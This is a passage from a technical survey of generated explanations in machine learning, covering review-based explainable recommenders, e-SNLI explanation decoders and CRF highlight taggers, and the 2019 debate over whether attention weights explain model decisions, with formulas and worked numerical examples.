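| Electronics | 1.123 | 1.107 | 12.38 | 13.95 |
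| Movies and TV | 1.005 | 0.985 | 12.37 | 16.20 |
| Yelp | 1.286 | 1.277 | 11.04 | 11.64 |

The rating errors fall by at most 2%. Li and colleagues credit the tips for the improvement, but they don't report results for NRT without the tip decoder. The text baselines copy a sentence from existing reviews, and one of them, LexRank, uses the true rating in selecting it. NRT still has a higher F1 than the baselines on all four datasets, though the margin on books is tiny. Its advantage is in precision. The tips are short, and on three of the four datasets they contain fewer of the user's words than the copied sentences do.

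### A reviewer's voice

The model computes both the tip and the rating from the same user and item vectors, and the GRU also receives the rating. But the decoder is trained on sentences that customers wrote about a product or a meal, so it learns to sound like a reviewer who gave that rating. On Amazon these sentences are the summary lines of reviews, and on Yelp they are users' tips or, if there are none, the first sentence of a review.

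Li and colleagues state that their aim is to simulate what a user would write after buying the item. It was mostly later researchers who treated the output as an explanation. One generated tip begins "I purchased this as a replacement" and then praises the sound. If a shopper received this tip with a recommendation, it would describe a purchase that never happened.

The paper gives eight chosen examples as evidence of whether the tips agree with the predicted ratings. Most do, but "Not bad for the price" accompanies a predicted rating of 4.34.

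### The explanation factor

*Towards Explainable NLP* (Liu, Yin and Wang, 2018) added the missing comparison to the loss. Its Generative Explanation Framework (GEF) works on a different task, in which the network reads a whole review and predicts its overall score. For product reviews from the website PCMag, it also writes three short comments, one favourable, one critical and one neutral. The human-written comments come from the site itself, so they at least summarise the judgement behind the reviewer's score.

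GEF adds a second classifier, trained beforehand to predict the score from the human comments alone. The explanation factor for a review $S$ uses three probabilities, all for the correct score:

$$EF(S) = |p_{\text{gen}} - p_{\text{human}}| + |p_{\text{gen}} - p_{\text{pred}}|$$

The second classifier computes $p_{\text{gen}}$ from the generated comments and $p_{\text{human}}$ from the human ones, while the task model computes $p_{\text{pred}}$ from the full review. If $L$ is the ordinary joint loss on score and explanation, GEF minimises the sum of $L\,(1 + EF)$ over the training data. In an invented example where $p_{\text{human}}$ is 0.7 and $p_{\text{pred}}$ is 0.6, a $p_{\text{gen}}$ of 0.2 gives $EF = |0.2 - 0.7| + |0.2 - 0.6| = 0.9$, which nearly doubles the loss. A $p_{\text{gen}}$ of 0.65 gives $EF = 0.1$ and raises the loss by a tenth.

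The formula can't reward an honest explanation when the task model is wrong, which is when honesty would matter most. Suppose the human comments clearly indicate the correct score, 0.8, but the task model predicts 0.2. Generated comments that indicate 0.2 give 0.6 + 0 = 0.6. Comments that indicate 0.8 give 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, and so does every value in between. The factor can't favour comments that fit the prediction, so the ordinary loss pulls the wording towards the human version.

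Accuracy rose slightly with GEF on both datasets. The second dataset, from the airline review site Skytrax, has five sub-scores for things like seats and food instead of written comments.

| Task model | Accuracy without GEF | Accuracy with GEF | Second classifier, given human explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCMag, text comments | 42.6% | 43.7% | 46.7% |
| Skytrax, LSTM | 38.1% | 39.2% | 45.0% |
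| Skytrax, convolutional network | 37.1% | 39.0% | 45.0% |

The comments also came closer to the human ones. BLEU-1, the share of generated words that also occur in the human text, rose from 36.1 to 40.1 for favourable comments and from 33.3 to 35.9 for critical ones. Crowd workers compared 100 pairs of explanations and preferred GEF's in 51% of judgements, a modest lead over the 42% for the version without it. Liu, Yin and Wang included only reviews that both versions had scored correctly, so the comparison doesn't show how good the comments are when the prediction is wrong. Some of the text is also confused. One critical comment on a monitor lists a "relatively high contrast ratio" among its faults.

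### PETER: one Transformer for both jobs

*Personalized Transformer for Explainable Recommendation* (Li, Zhang and Chen, 2021) replaced the separate networks with a small two-layer Transformer called PETER. It processes a single sequence consisting of the user ID, the item ID and then the words of the explanation. A small MLP still predicts the rating from the final vector at the user's position, while the model generates the words from the positions after the item.

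A plain Transformer learned to ignore the user and item IDs and write the same sentences for different users, because any one ID is far rarer in the data than a common word. On Yelp, only 1% of its sentences were unique. Li, Zhang and Chen diagnosed the fault with a heatmap of attention weights, which were large on the marker that opens the sentence and small on the user and item. They added a task called context prediction, in which the vector at the item's position must predict all the words of the explanation at once, regardless of order. This forces the IDs to carry information about words.

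PETER predicted ratings as accurately as NRT on Yelp and Amazon, and slightly less accurately on the hotel site TripAdvisor. Its text scored higher than NRT's on BLEU-4, which counts matching four-word sequences (0.73 against 0.65 on Yelp), but only 8% of its TripAdvisor sentences were unique. For a guest who had written "the rooms are spacious and the bathroom has a large tub", it produced "the pool area is nice and the gym is very well equipped". A variant, PETER+, also receives a feature from the sentence the user actually wrote, such as "rooms", which helps it name the right topic far more often.

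The TripAdvisor experiments cast some doubt on the idea that ratings and text help each other. Removing the rating loss slightly improved the text, and removing context prediction slightly improved the rating predictions. Unlike NRT, PETER also doesn't use the predicted rating when generating text.

### Whether the text fits the rating

Raczyński, Lango and Stefanowski (2023), in *The Problem of Coherence in Natural Language Explanations of Recommendations*, had people check PETER+'s explanations by hand and found cases such as "the cast is very good" given as the reason for a predicted rating of 1. In 26% to 30% of the sampled training records, the sentence also did not fit the rating the same user had given. The datasets' makers had extracted single sentences from reviews automatically, so a sentence praising the cast may well have come from a customer who hated the film.

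Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Coherency Improved Explainable Recommendation via Large Language Model*, tested the effect of restoring the link between the predicted rating and the text. Their system, CIER, uses a pretrained language model that predicts the rating and then writes with that rating as part of its input. They also ran it with the rating hidden from the writing step. The table gives the percentage of texts in the two studies that human judges found consistent with the predicted rating.

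| Texts | Yelp | Amazon | TripAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETER+ (2023 study) | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Users' own sentences and ratings (2023 study) | 73.5 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| PETER (2025 study) | 62.0 | 63.0 | 84.0 |
| CIER, rating hidden (2025 study) | 69.5 | 60.5 | 83.5 |
| CIER (2025 study) | 73.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 |

Access to the rating helped on every dataset, but only the Amazon gain is large for a sample of 100 examples per dataset. TripAdvisor's high figures are partly due to its mostly favourable ratings, which a positive sentence will usually match. Automatic judges accepted more texts than people did. For example, GPT-4 accepted 87% of PETER's Yelp texts, while human judges accepted 62%.

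Pan and Wei (2026), in *Curr-RLCER*, instead rewarded a language model during training when a sentiment classifier correctly predicted the user's true rating from the explanation alone. Removing this reward lowered the model's score on baby products from 0.92 to 0.83. Half of that score measures accuracy against the true rating, so it does not measure agreement alone. The model also received review text as input, which makes its large lead over NRT and PETER hard to interpret.

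Agreement with the rating is a weak test of an explanation, since "great film" fits every five-star prediction. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) tested six systems whose texts closely resembled the reference explanations in meaning. The available evidence supported between 4% and 33% of their individual statements. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) adds that even a true statement can contradict the user's known preferences.

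Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) argue in *FIRE* that such faults come from using reviews as training explanations, which confuses a customer's opinion with the system's reasoning. Their system predicts a favourable, neutral or unfavourable verdict from readable features, such as how often a user's reviews mention a particular need. A method called SHAP calculates how much each feature contributed to the verdict, and a language model writes a sentence from the largest contributions. The system's predictions were about as accurate as PETER's. The sentences are based on features that affected the verdict, but the language model must also connect them ("perfectly matching your needs"), and SHAP's scores for single features do not establish that connection.

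*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) searches the user's history for the interactions that, if edited, would change the recommendation. A language model then describes what those interactions have in common. The description's informativeness score is its match with those interactions minus its match with the rest of the history, so a description that fits the whole history equally well scores close to zero.

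## Explaining entailment: a BiLSTM with a sentence decoder or a CRF tagger, 2018 to 2019

The people who wrote the sentences in e-SNLI, the source of the example of the smiling and frowning children, were trying to explain a label, whereas people who review a film or a hotel are not trying to explain a recommendation. They also highlighted words in the same sentence pairs, so researchers can use the same examples to train one module to write sentences and another to pick out words. Camburu and colleagues built sentence decoders on the dataset in 2018. In *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019) trained a tagger on the highlights and compared it with attention weights.

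### Collecting and checking the explanations

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "esnli"* lists 549,367 training pairs, 9,842 validation pairs and 9,824 test pairs. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation or test pair has three. The explanations were written by 6,325 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), gives an average of 86 explanations per worker, with a standard deviation of 403. With a spread that wide, the busiest workers must have written about 2,000 or more each.

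The rules for highlighting depended on the label. For entailment pairs, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, because they tended to look for details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis instead of the reverse. The web form rejected any explanation that had fewer than three words, copied either sentence, or used fewer than half of the highlighted words.

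Workers could still get past these checks with a formula such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, of which there were 56 according to *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets. A program flagged every explanation fewer than ten character edits from a template, and workers replaced the flagged ones, which made up 11% of the total. A few uninformative explanations still got through. In one training row on Hugging Face, about a farmer and a horse-drawn cart, the explanation just repeats the two sentences, labelled "Sentence 1" and "Sentence 2". For *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar dropped every training example whose explanation contained the whole premise or hypothesis, which left about 532,000 examples.

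Camburu and colleagues also graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations. For entailment, an explanation had to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise didn't already state, and it earned partial credit if it justified only some of those parts. For neutral and contradiction, one good reason was enough. The error rate was 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral and 9.38% for contradiction. The paper reports a total of 9.62%, which looks too low. In a code notebook, Potts counted almost equal numbers of the three labels in SNLI's training data, so a random sample with these error rates should have a total of about 12%.

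Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, translated the premise, explanation and hypothesis of entailment pairs into formal logic and checked whether the hypothesis followed from the other two. It did in 62.74% of cases, but half of those arguments contained something unnecessary, often because the explanation repeated the hypothesis. Another 17.65% lacked a plausible extra premise, 9.80% contained a logical error and 9.80% had no argument that the annotators could identify. The sample had only 51 explanations, and the missing premises are a mild fault because people normally leave out what a reader already knows. Still, a decoder that imitated its training data perfectly would also write invalid arguments.

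The workers also had to justify a label someone else had chosen. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) calls an explanation "ecologically valid" only if the same person picks the label and explains it. People often disagree about labels in this task, so some e-SNLI workers were probably justifying labels they would not have chosen.

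### From two sentences to one vector

Camburu and colleagues added a decoder to an existing classifier called InferSent. The classifier replaces each word with a fixed pretrained vector, then runs a BiLSTM over each sentence separately. Each direction of the BiLSTM produces 2,048 numbers per word, for a total of 4,096.

Max-pooling reduces a sentence to a single vector by keeping the largest value in each of the 4,096 positions. If $u$ is the resulting vector for the premise and $v$ the one for the hypothesis, the vector for the pair is:

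$$f = [\,u,\; v,\; |u-v|,\; u \odot v\,]$$

The brackets join the four parts end to end, which gives 16,384 numbers. In a made-up example with two numbers per word, the BiLSTM gives "Children" the vector (0.2, −0.1), "smiling" (0.9, 0.3) and "waving" (0.4, 0.5), and the other words of the premise have smaller values. Then $u$ is (0.9, 0.5), with the first number from "smiling" and the second from "waving". If $v$ is (0.3, 0.4), the differences are (0.6, 0.1) and the products are (0.27, 0.20), so $f$ is (0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1, 0.27, 0.20).

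An MLP with three layers of 512 units turns $f$ into the label scores. Because the layers have no non-linear functions between them, together they can compute only what a single linear layer could. The model must therefore compare the two sentences in the BiLSTM and in the last two parts of $f$.

The LSTM decoder receives $f$ and the label. Its memory holds 512 numbers and starts from $f$. Camburu also tried GRUs, which the recommender researchers chose, but LSTMs did better in every experiment.

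### Explaining a label after the classifier has chosen it

Adding the decoder barely reduced accuracy. Over five training runs, the original classifier averaged 84.01% on the test set, and the version with the decoder averaged 83.96%.

The explanations were much less successful, scoring 34.68%. Camburu and colleagues graded the output for the first 100 test pairs, using the same partial credit as before, and counted only the 80 pairs that the classifier had labelled correctly. In the thesis, Camburu explains that "correct" here means a sound argument for the true label, which is different from a faithful account of the model's decision. Camburu also notes that the decoder receives $f$ and the label but has no access to the layers of the classifier's MLP.

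Joint training had some effect on the encoder that the classifier and the decoder share. Camburu and colleagues froze the encoder and used its sentence vectors for ten other tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. The encoder trained with explanations was significantly better than the original on four tasks and significantly worse on one. A control whose decoder only had to reproduce the two input sentences was worse on six and better on two, so the gain came from the explanations rather than from having a decoder. Most of the differences were less than one percentage point.

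When Camburu and colleagues tested the trained model on other datasets without further training, its explanations were usually incorrect even when its labels were right. On MultiNLI, which covers many genres of written and spoken English, the classifier was right 57.16% of the time, well above the one third expected from guessing. But among the first 100 pairs, only 1.92% of the explanations for correctly labelled pairs were correct. Most were nonsense or off topic, so they did not express what had led the classifier to its correct labels. The decoder was trained only on sentences about photographs, which may be why it failed on MultiNLI. On SICK-E, whose sentences are more like SNLI's, the classifier was right 53.54% of the time, and 30.64% of the explanations for correctly labelled pairs among the first 100 were correct.

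Camburu and colleagues also tested whether a decoder could write correct explanations using only the verbal cues that reveal SNLI labels. They trained one network to write an explanation from the hypothesis alone and another to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test pairs, the label network got 66 right, while the explanations scored 6.83. They conclude that spurious cues are about ten times less useful for explanations than for labels, and the thesis presents this as evidence that models which generate correct explanations are more reliable.

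The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Guessing gets a third of the labels right but almost no explanations, and an explanation usually has to mention something in the premise, which this decoder never received. Even the full model's explanations earned only about 28 points on the same 100 pairs, if explanations given with wrong labels count as zero. A model that receives both sentences can still use its MLP to pick "contradiction" from a telltale word in the hypothesis, while its decoder uses the premise to write a proper reason.

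### Writing the explanation first

Camburu and colleagues then reversed the order, separately training one network to write the explanation and another to predict the label from it. They built two versions of the explanation network. In the plain version, the LSTM receives only $f$, so it must recover "frowning" from a vector that blends all the words together.

In the other version, the decoder uses attention to go back to the individual words. Let $h_i$ be the BiLSTM's vector for word $i$ of the premise and $d$ the decoder's memory at the current step. Then:

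$$e_i = \tanh(W_d d + b_d)\cdot\tanh(W_1 h_i + b_1) , \qquad c = \sum_i a_i \tanh(W_2 h_i + b_2)$$

Softmax again turns the scores $e_i$ into the weights $a_i$, and training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. A second module with the same structure but its own parameters does the same for the hypothesis. To produce each word, the decoder takes as input the two averages $c$ and the vector of the previous word. When it is about to write "frown", the decoder can put most of its weight on "frowning".

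| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 84.01% | – | – | – |
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% | 10.58 | 22.40 |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.59% | 49.80% | 8.95 | 24.14 |
| Explain-then-predict with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% | 6.10 | 27.58 |

Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per word. A perplexity of 10.58 means the decoder was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10.58 equally likely words.

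The gain from 34.68% to 49.80% does not show that explaining first is better. Camburu and colleagues chose the predict-then-explain model for its label accuracy and the other two for their perplexity. The decoders differ in size, 512 against 1,024, and the encoder in the predict-then-explain model must also support a classifier.

The gain from attention is less confounded, because the two explain-then-predict versions have the same order, decoder size and selection rule. The gain is about 12 explanations out of roughly 80, based on a single set of grades. Here, attention improved the decoder's explanations but made almost no difference to the labels.

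BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a text shares with human references, helps little in judging these sentences. When Camburu and colleagues scored the third human explanation for each pair against the first two, it reached only 22.51. The attention model scored higher, at 27.58, even though its explanations earned less than two-thirds of the available credit. One pair on Hugging Face shows how human explanations can score so low. The premise describes a man playing guitar with a drummer, and the hypothesis has two men playing on a street corner. Two of the human explanations object that the drummer may not be a man, and the third objects that they may not be on a street corner. All three explanations are good but share few words. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) likewise treats BLEU as only a starting point and relies on ratings from crowd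 workers.

### Recovering the label from the explanation

Camburu and colleagues tested how reliably a label can be predicted from its explanation by training a classifier, made of a BiLSTM and an MLP, on human explanations without the premise or the hypothesis. It predicted the correct label for 96.83% of the test pairs.

That is nearly 13 points better than the classifier that receives the actual sentences. The people who wrote the explanations already knew the label and were writing to support it, which makes the difference less surprising. A network can easily extract the label from e-SNLI explanations, but it may not be using the reasoning in them to do so.

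The phrasing of an explanation carries much of the information about its label. In a passage that *Teach Me to Explain* quotes, Camburu and colleagues say that the explanations largely follow templates specific to each label, and they list 28 of the most common. They did not repeat the test on explanations without these templates, so we don't know how much of the 96.83% depends on them.

In one of Camburu and colleagues' examples, a faulty explanation leads to the correct label. The premise describes three firefighters coming out of a subway station, the hypothesis describes them putting out a fire inside it, and the correct label is neutral. The plain explain-then-predict model wrote that the firemen "are putting out of a subway station", which "doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire". Camburu and colleagues scored this explanation zero because of the one wrong verb. The second network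 still predicted "neutral" from this explanation, which fits the pattern "The fact that ... doesn't imply" on their list of neutral templates.

This bears on their claim that the design makes it easier to trust that a correct label has the right reasons behind it. In the attention version, the explanations behind correct labels scored 64.27%. The second network received only those explanations, so in many of the remaining cases it must have predicted the right label from a sentence that did not properly justify it.

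The accuracy figures also suggest that the decision is made while the first network writes the explanation. The second network gets 96.83% with human explanations, but the whole system gets about 82% with generated ones, so most of the errors must come from the first network. An explanation that begins with "Just because" in effect determines the label "neutral" before it gives any reason. Camburu's thesis says only that reversing the order makes faithful explanations more likely, and a later chapter reports that the attention version can be made to write explanations that contradict each other.

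### Scoring a whole sequence of tags

Thorne and colleagues wanted highlights instead of sentences. They were mainly interested in producing these without training on human highlights, and they built the CRF tagger as a fully supervised baseline. It tags each word of the premise and the hypothesis "yes" if the word belongs to the explanation and "no" if it doesn't.

An LSTM produces a vector of 200 numbers for each word, and attention between the two sentences gives each word a weight. The tagger multiplies each word's vector by its weight and uses the result to score each tag. A classifier predicts the label from the same encoded sentences, and the label loss and the tagging loss count equally in training.

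The simplest tagger would take the better-scoring tag for each word on its own. The CRF comes from work on finding names in text, where that approach can produce impossible sequences, such as the start of a place name followed by the middle of a person's name. Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, whose design Thorne and colleagues adopted, score the whole sequence at once:

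$$s(X, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P_{i,\,y_i} + \sum_{i=0}^{n} A_{y_i,\,y_{i+1}}$$

Here $X$ is the sentence and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tags. $P_{i,\,y_i}$ is the network's score for giving word $i$ the tag $y_i$, and $A_{y_i,\,y_{i+1}}$ is a learned score for tag $y_{i+1}$ coming directly after tag $y_i$. The extra tags $y_0$ and $y_{n+1}$ mark the start and end of the sentence. The transition scores $A$ are the same at every position, as *Bidirectional LSTM-CRF Models for Sequence Tagging* (2015) notes of an earlier version.

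Softmax over all possible sequences $y'$ turns the score into a probability:

$$p(y \mid X) = \frac{\exp\big(s(X, y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(s(X, y')\big)}$$

The training loss is $-\ln p$ for the sequence of tags that matches the human highlights.

The hypothesis "The kids are frowning" has four words, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to tag it. Suppose the network gives the word scores below, two equal tags in a row add 0.5, and a change of tag, the start, and the end add nothing. These numbers are invented.

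| Word | Score for "no" | Score for "yes" | Best total ending in "no" | Best total ending in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| kids | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| are | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| frowning | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 6.8 |

Tagging each word on its own gives no, yes, no, yes, because "kids" scores slightly higher for "yes" than for "no". This sequence scores 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 2.0 = 6.0, with nothing added for transitions. The sequence no, no, no, yes has word scores of 2.0 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 2.0 = 5.8, plus 0.5 for each of its two repeated tags, for a total of 6.8. The CRF chooses the higher-scoring sequence, so it tags "kids" as "no".

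To get probabilities, the program raises e to the total of each of the 16 sequences and divides each result by their sum, about 2,713. For the winning sequence, exp(6.8) ≈ 898, which gives a probability of 0.33. The sequences no-yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes-yes tie for second place with a total of 6.0. For each, exp(6.0) ≈ 403, which gives a probability of 0.15. If a person had highlighted only "frowning", the loss would be −ln 0.33, or about 1.1.

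Listing every tag sequence soon becomes impractical, since a 20-word premise has more than a million. The standard shortcut is the Viterbi algorithm, which *Named Entity Recognition with Bidirectional LSTM-CNNs* (2015) names for this step. It goes through the sentence one word at a time and keeps only the best total ending in each tag, as in the last two columns of the table. For "kids" with the tag "no", it compares 2.0 + 0.5 (after a "no") with 0.0 + 0.0 (after a "yes"), then adds 0.8 to the larger to get 3.3. After the last word, it picks the higher total, 6.8, and traces back the choices that led there. The same procedure computes the sum for the normalisation if it adds up exponentials instead of taking the maximum.

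A CRF is less useful here than in name finding because there are only two tags and no forbidden sequences. Apart from the start and end scores, it has four transition scores, which capture little more than whether highlighted words tend to come in runs. Thorne and colleagues do not report results without the CRF, so its contribution is unknown.

### Making attention weights more selective

For the comparison, Thorne and colleagues turned attention weights into highlights by keeping the words above a cutoff. They also tried to make the weights themselves more selective by adding three penalties to the training loss. If $a^p_i$ and $a^h_j$ are the weights on the words of the premise and the hypothesis, the penalties for one pair are:

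$$\begin{aligned}
R_1 &= -\sum_i a^p_i \ln a^p_i - \sum_j a^h_j \ln a^h_j\\
R_2 &= \big(\max_i a^p_i - t\big)^2 + \big(\max_j a^h_j - 1\big)^2\\
R_3 &= \big(\min_i a^p_i\big)^2 + \big(\min_j a^h_j\big)^2
\end{aligned}$$

$R_1$ is large when the weights are spread evenly. $R_2$ favours at least one strongly weighted word in each sentence by setting $t = 1$, except in the premise of a neutral pair, where annotators could not highlight any words and $t = 0$. $R_3$ pushes the smallest weight towards zero. If the four words of the hypothesis each have a weight of 0.25, they contribute 1.39 to $R_1$, 0.56 to $R_2$ and 0.06 to $R_3$. If "frowning" has a weight of 0.85 and the other words have 0.05 each, the contributions fall to 0.59, 0.02 and 0.003.

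None of the penalties uses the highlighted words directly, but the highlights had some influence because Thorne and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best agreement with them on the development pairs.

They also ran two methods that use only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME, which Wu and Mooney used on images, here deletes words and records how the label changes. Anchors replaces words and searches for a small set of words that, if kept, preserves the label however the other words change.

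### Agreement with human highlights

Precision ($P$) is the share of selected words that people had highlighted, and recall ($R$) is the share of highlighted words that the method selected. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. The last row of the table shows a method that selects every word, so its recall is 100%. Thorne and colleagues give its precision, and its F1 follows from the formula.

| Method | Premise precision | Premise F1 | Hypothesis precision | Hypothesis F1 | Seconds per pair |
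|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-CRF tagger | 86.91 | 55.70 | 81.16 | 65.41 | 0.02 |
| Attention with a cutoff | 19.96 | 19.56 | 46.70 | 39.89 | 0.01 |
| Attention with all three penalties | 19.23 | 22.18 | 53.38 | 57.78 | not given |
| LIME | 60.56 | 53.72 | 57.04 | 61.58 | 64 |
| Anchors | 42.06 | 27.14 | 53.12 | 58.03 | 10 |
| Every word | 18.5 | about 31 | 35.2 | about 52 | – |

On the premise, plain attention did worse than selecting every word. Its precision of 19.96% is barely above the 18.5% for the whole sentence, so people were hardly more likely to have highlighted a word with a large weight than any other word. The penalties clearly improved results on the hypothesis, mainly by raising recall from 34.92% to 62.97%, but F1 is still only about 6 points above that of selecting every word.

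LIME analysed the same attention model, also without learning from human highlights. Its much better scores suggest that people often considered the words whose removal changed the label important, while the attention weights favoured other words. Thorne and colleagues connect this with Jain and Wallace's finding, from the same year, that attention often disagrees with other measures of importance. The classifier's design may partly explain the mismatch. According to the printed formula, the classifier receives only the final LSTM vector of each sentence, scaled by the attention weight at that position, so the weight on an earlier word can affect the label only by changing that scaling.

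The CRF tagger has the highest F1 on both sentences, as expected, since it is the only method trained on the highlights. It selected few words, with a recall of 40.98% on the premise and 54.79% on the hypothesis, but people had highlighted most of the words it selected.

Thorne and colleagues found that the tagger tended to select common words that often appear in highlights, such as "man", "woman", "dog" and "people", over the words that mattered in the particular pair. They trace this to how SNLI was made. Workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label, and usually kept the subject. In 60% of 250 surveyed pairs, the two sentences shared all or part of the subject phrase. A word that appears in all three hypotheses doesn't help to tell them apart. Most of the words the tagger selected most often were also missing from other researchers' lists of words that correlate strongly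 with a label.

The method with the best score in the table tended to highlight words that explain little about the decision. F1 measures agreement with people's highlights, so a tagger can score well by learning which words people tend to highlight. A highlighter that accurately showed which words the network used could score badly. If the network reacted only to "frowning", for example, the highlighter would miss every word that people had marked in the premise.

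Thorne and colleagues call the CRF part of their model a decoder, which in tagging means a component that searches for the best sequence of tags. It selects words from the input and does not generate text. Like Camburu and colleagues' LSTM, it is a separate module beside a classifier and learns from human explanations rather than from the classifier's computation.

The tagger's output is also easier to grade than the decoder's. A program can compare thousands of tag sequences with human highlights, whereas Camburu and colleagues had to judge sentences by hand, 100 pairs at a time. In *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, Abzianidze (2023) calls this the main weakness of the sentences in e-SNLI, and adds that the highlights don't show how the words are related.

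## Do attention weights explain a decision? The debate from 2019

When Thorne and colleagues turned attention weights into highlights on e-SNLI, the results matched human highlights poorly. A heatmap that disagrees with people can still be faithful if the decision depended on the words with large weights. Before 2019, researchers who published attention heatmaps as explanations mostly assumed that it did. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky wrote in 2016 that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". De-Arteaga and colleagues used the weights on words such as "she" to check for gender bias in a network that guesses people's occupations.

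### Two tests of attention as an explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether large attention weights mark the words responsible for a prediction. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and moving them to different words should change the prediction. The researchers trained BiLSTMs with one attention layer on data that included film reviews, hospital notes and SNLI. For SNLI, the network computed weights over the words of the premise.

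They compared the weights with two other measures. One is the gradient for each word, the quantity behind Grad-CAM, with the attention weights held fixed. The other, leave-one-out, deletes the word, runs the network again and records the total variation distance (TVD) between the old probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell}|p_\ell-q_\ell|$$

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If attention ranks "smiling" above "waving" above "camera", and gradients rank "smiling" above "camera" above "waving", two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A τ of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

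| Task and class | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, no BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb), negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

A τ of 0.42 means that the two measures agree on the order of about 71% of word pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Jain and Wallace call such correlations weak, but concede that how strong they should be is subjective. They also accept that the many irrelevant words in a text add noise to τ. But noise alone can't explain the low values, because it would also have lowered those in the last column, which come from a simpler network that processes each word separately. Gradients and leave-one-out also agreed with each other better than either did with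 attention, except on SNLI, where attention agreed with leave-one-out at least as well as gradients did.

For the second test, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely affected the prediction, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for the most different weights $\tilde a$ that left the prediction almost unchanged:

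$$\max_{\tilde a}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde a,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde a),\hat y(a)\big)\le\epsilon$$

Here $a$ is the original set of weights, $\hat y$ is the network's output, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01 for classification. The full version searches for several alternative sets of weights at once and rewards differences between them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For example, swapping the largest and smallest of the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives a JSD of 0.25.

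For many texts, the search found weights that were almost as far from the originals as possible. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", from "what a waste of time", and the network's output was 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. The alternative weights emphasised "was", and the output was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace conclude that one cannot say the network reached its prediction because it attended to "waste".

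### Erasing the vectors with the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding standard, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how earlier layers produced them. Their main model computes attention over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences. After training, they set the largest sentence weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Setting the 0.67 weight above to zero, for example, would leave 0.73 and 0.27 on the other two vectors.

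On four datasets, in about 8% to 12% of cases, erasing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the decision while erasing a random one did not. The reverse was much rarer, so the weights carry some information. But in 84% to 90% of cases, neither erasure changed the decision. This may be partly due to repetition in the text rather than a fault in the weights, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences, and those that remain can support the same decision.

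Serrano and Smith then erased vectors one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures. For every model with an encoder that mixed information between words or sentences, ranking by gradient took fewer erasures than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance and should not be used to justify a decision.

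### Why a weight on a vector is not a weight on a word

Both studies found that attention was more informative when each vector represented only its own word. The reason can be seen in Jain and Wallace's networks, where the last layer is linear, so each vector adds its own score, multiplied by its attention weight, to the total. The table gives invented scores for "contradiction" in two networks with the same attention weights.

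| | Weight | Score, words kept separate | Score, context mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| smiling | 0.67 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| waving | 0.24 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| camera | 0.09 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Weighted total | | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Probability of contradiction | | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Probability after swapping 0.67 and 0.09 | | 0.58 | 0.87 |

In the network with context mixed in, a BiLSTM has copied the evidence from "smiling" into the vectors for "waving" and "camera". Moving the weight to "camera" makes almost no difference because the network still receives that evidence. The same may have happened with the film review. If the vector for "was" contains information from "waste", the two heatmaps show the same evidence in different positions.

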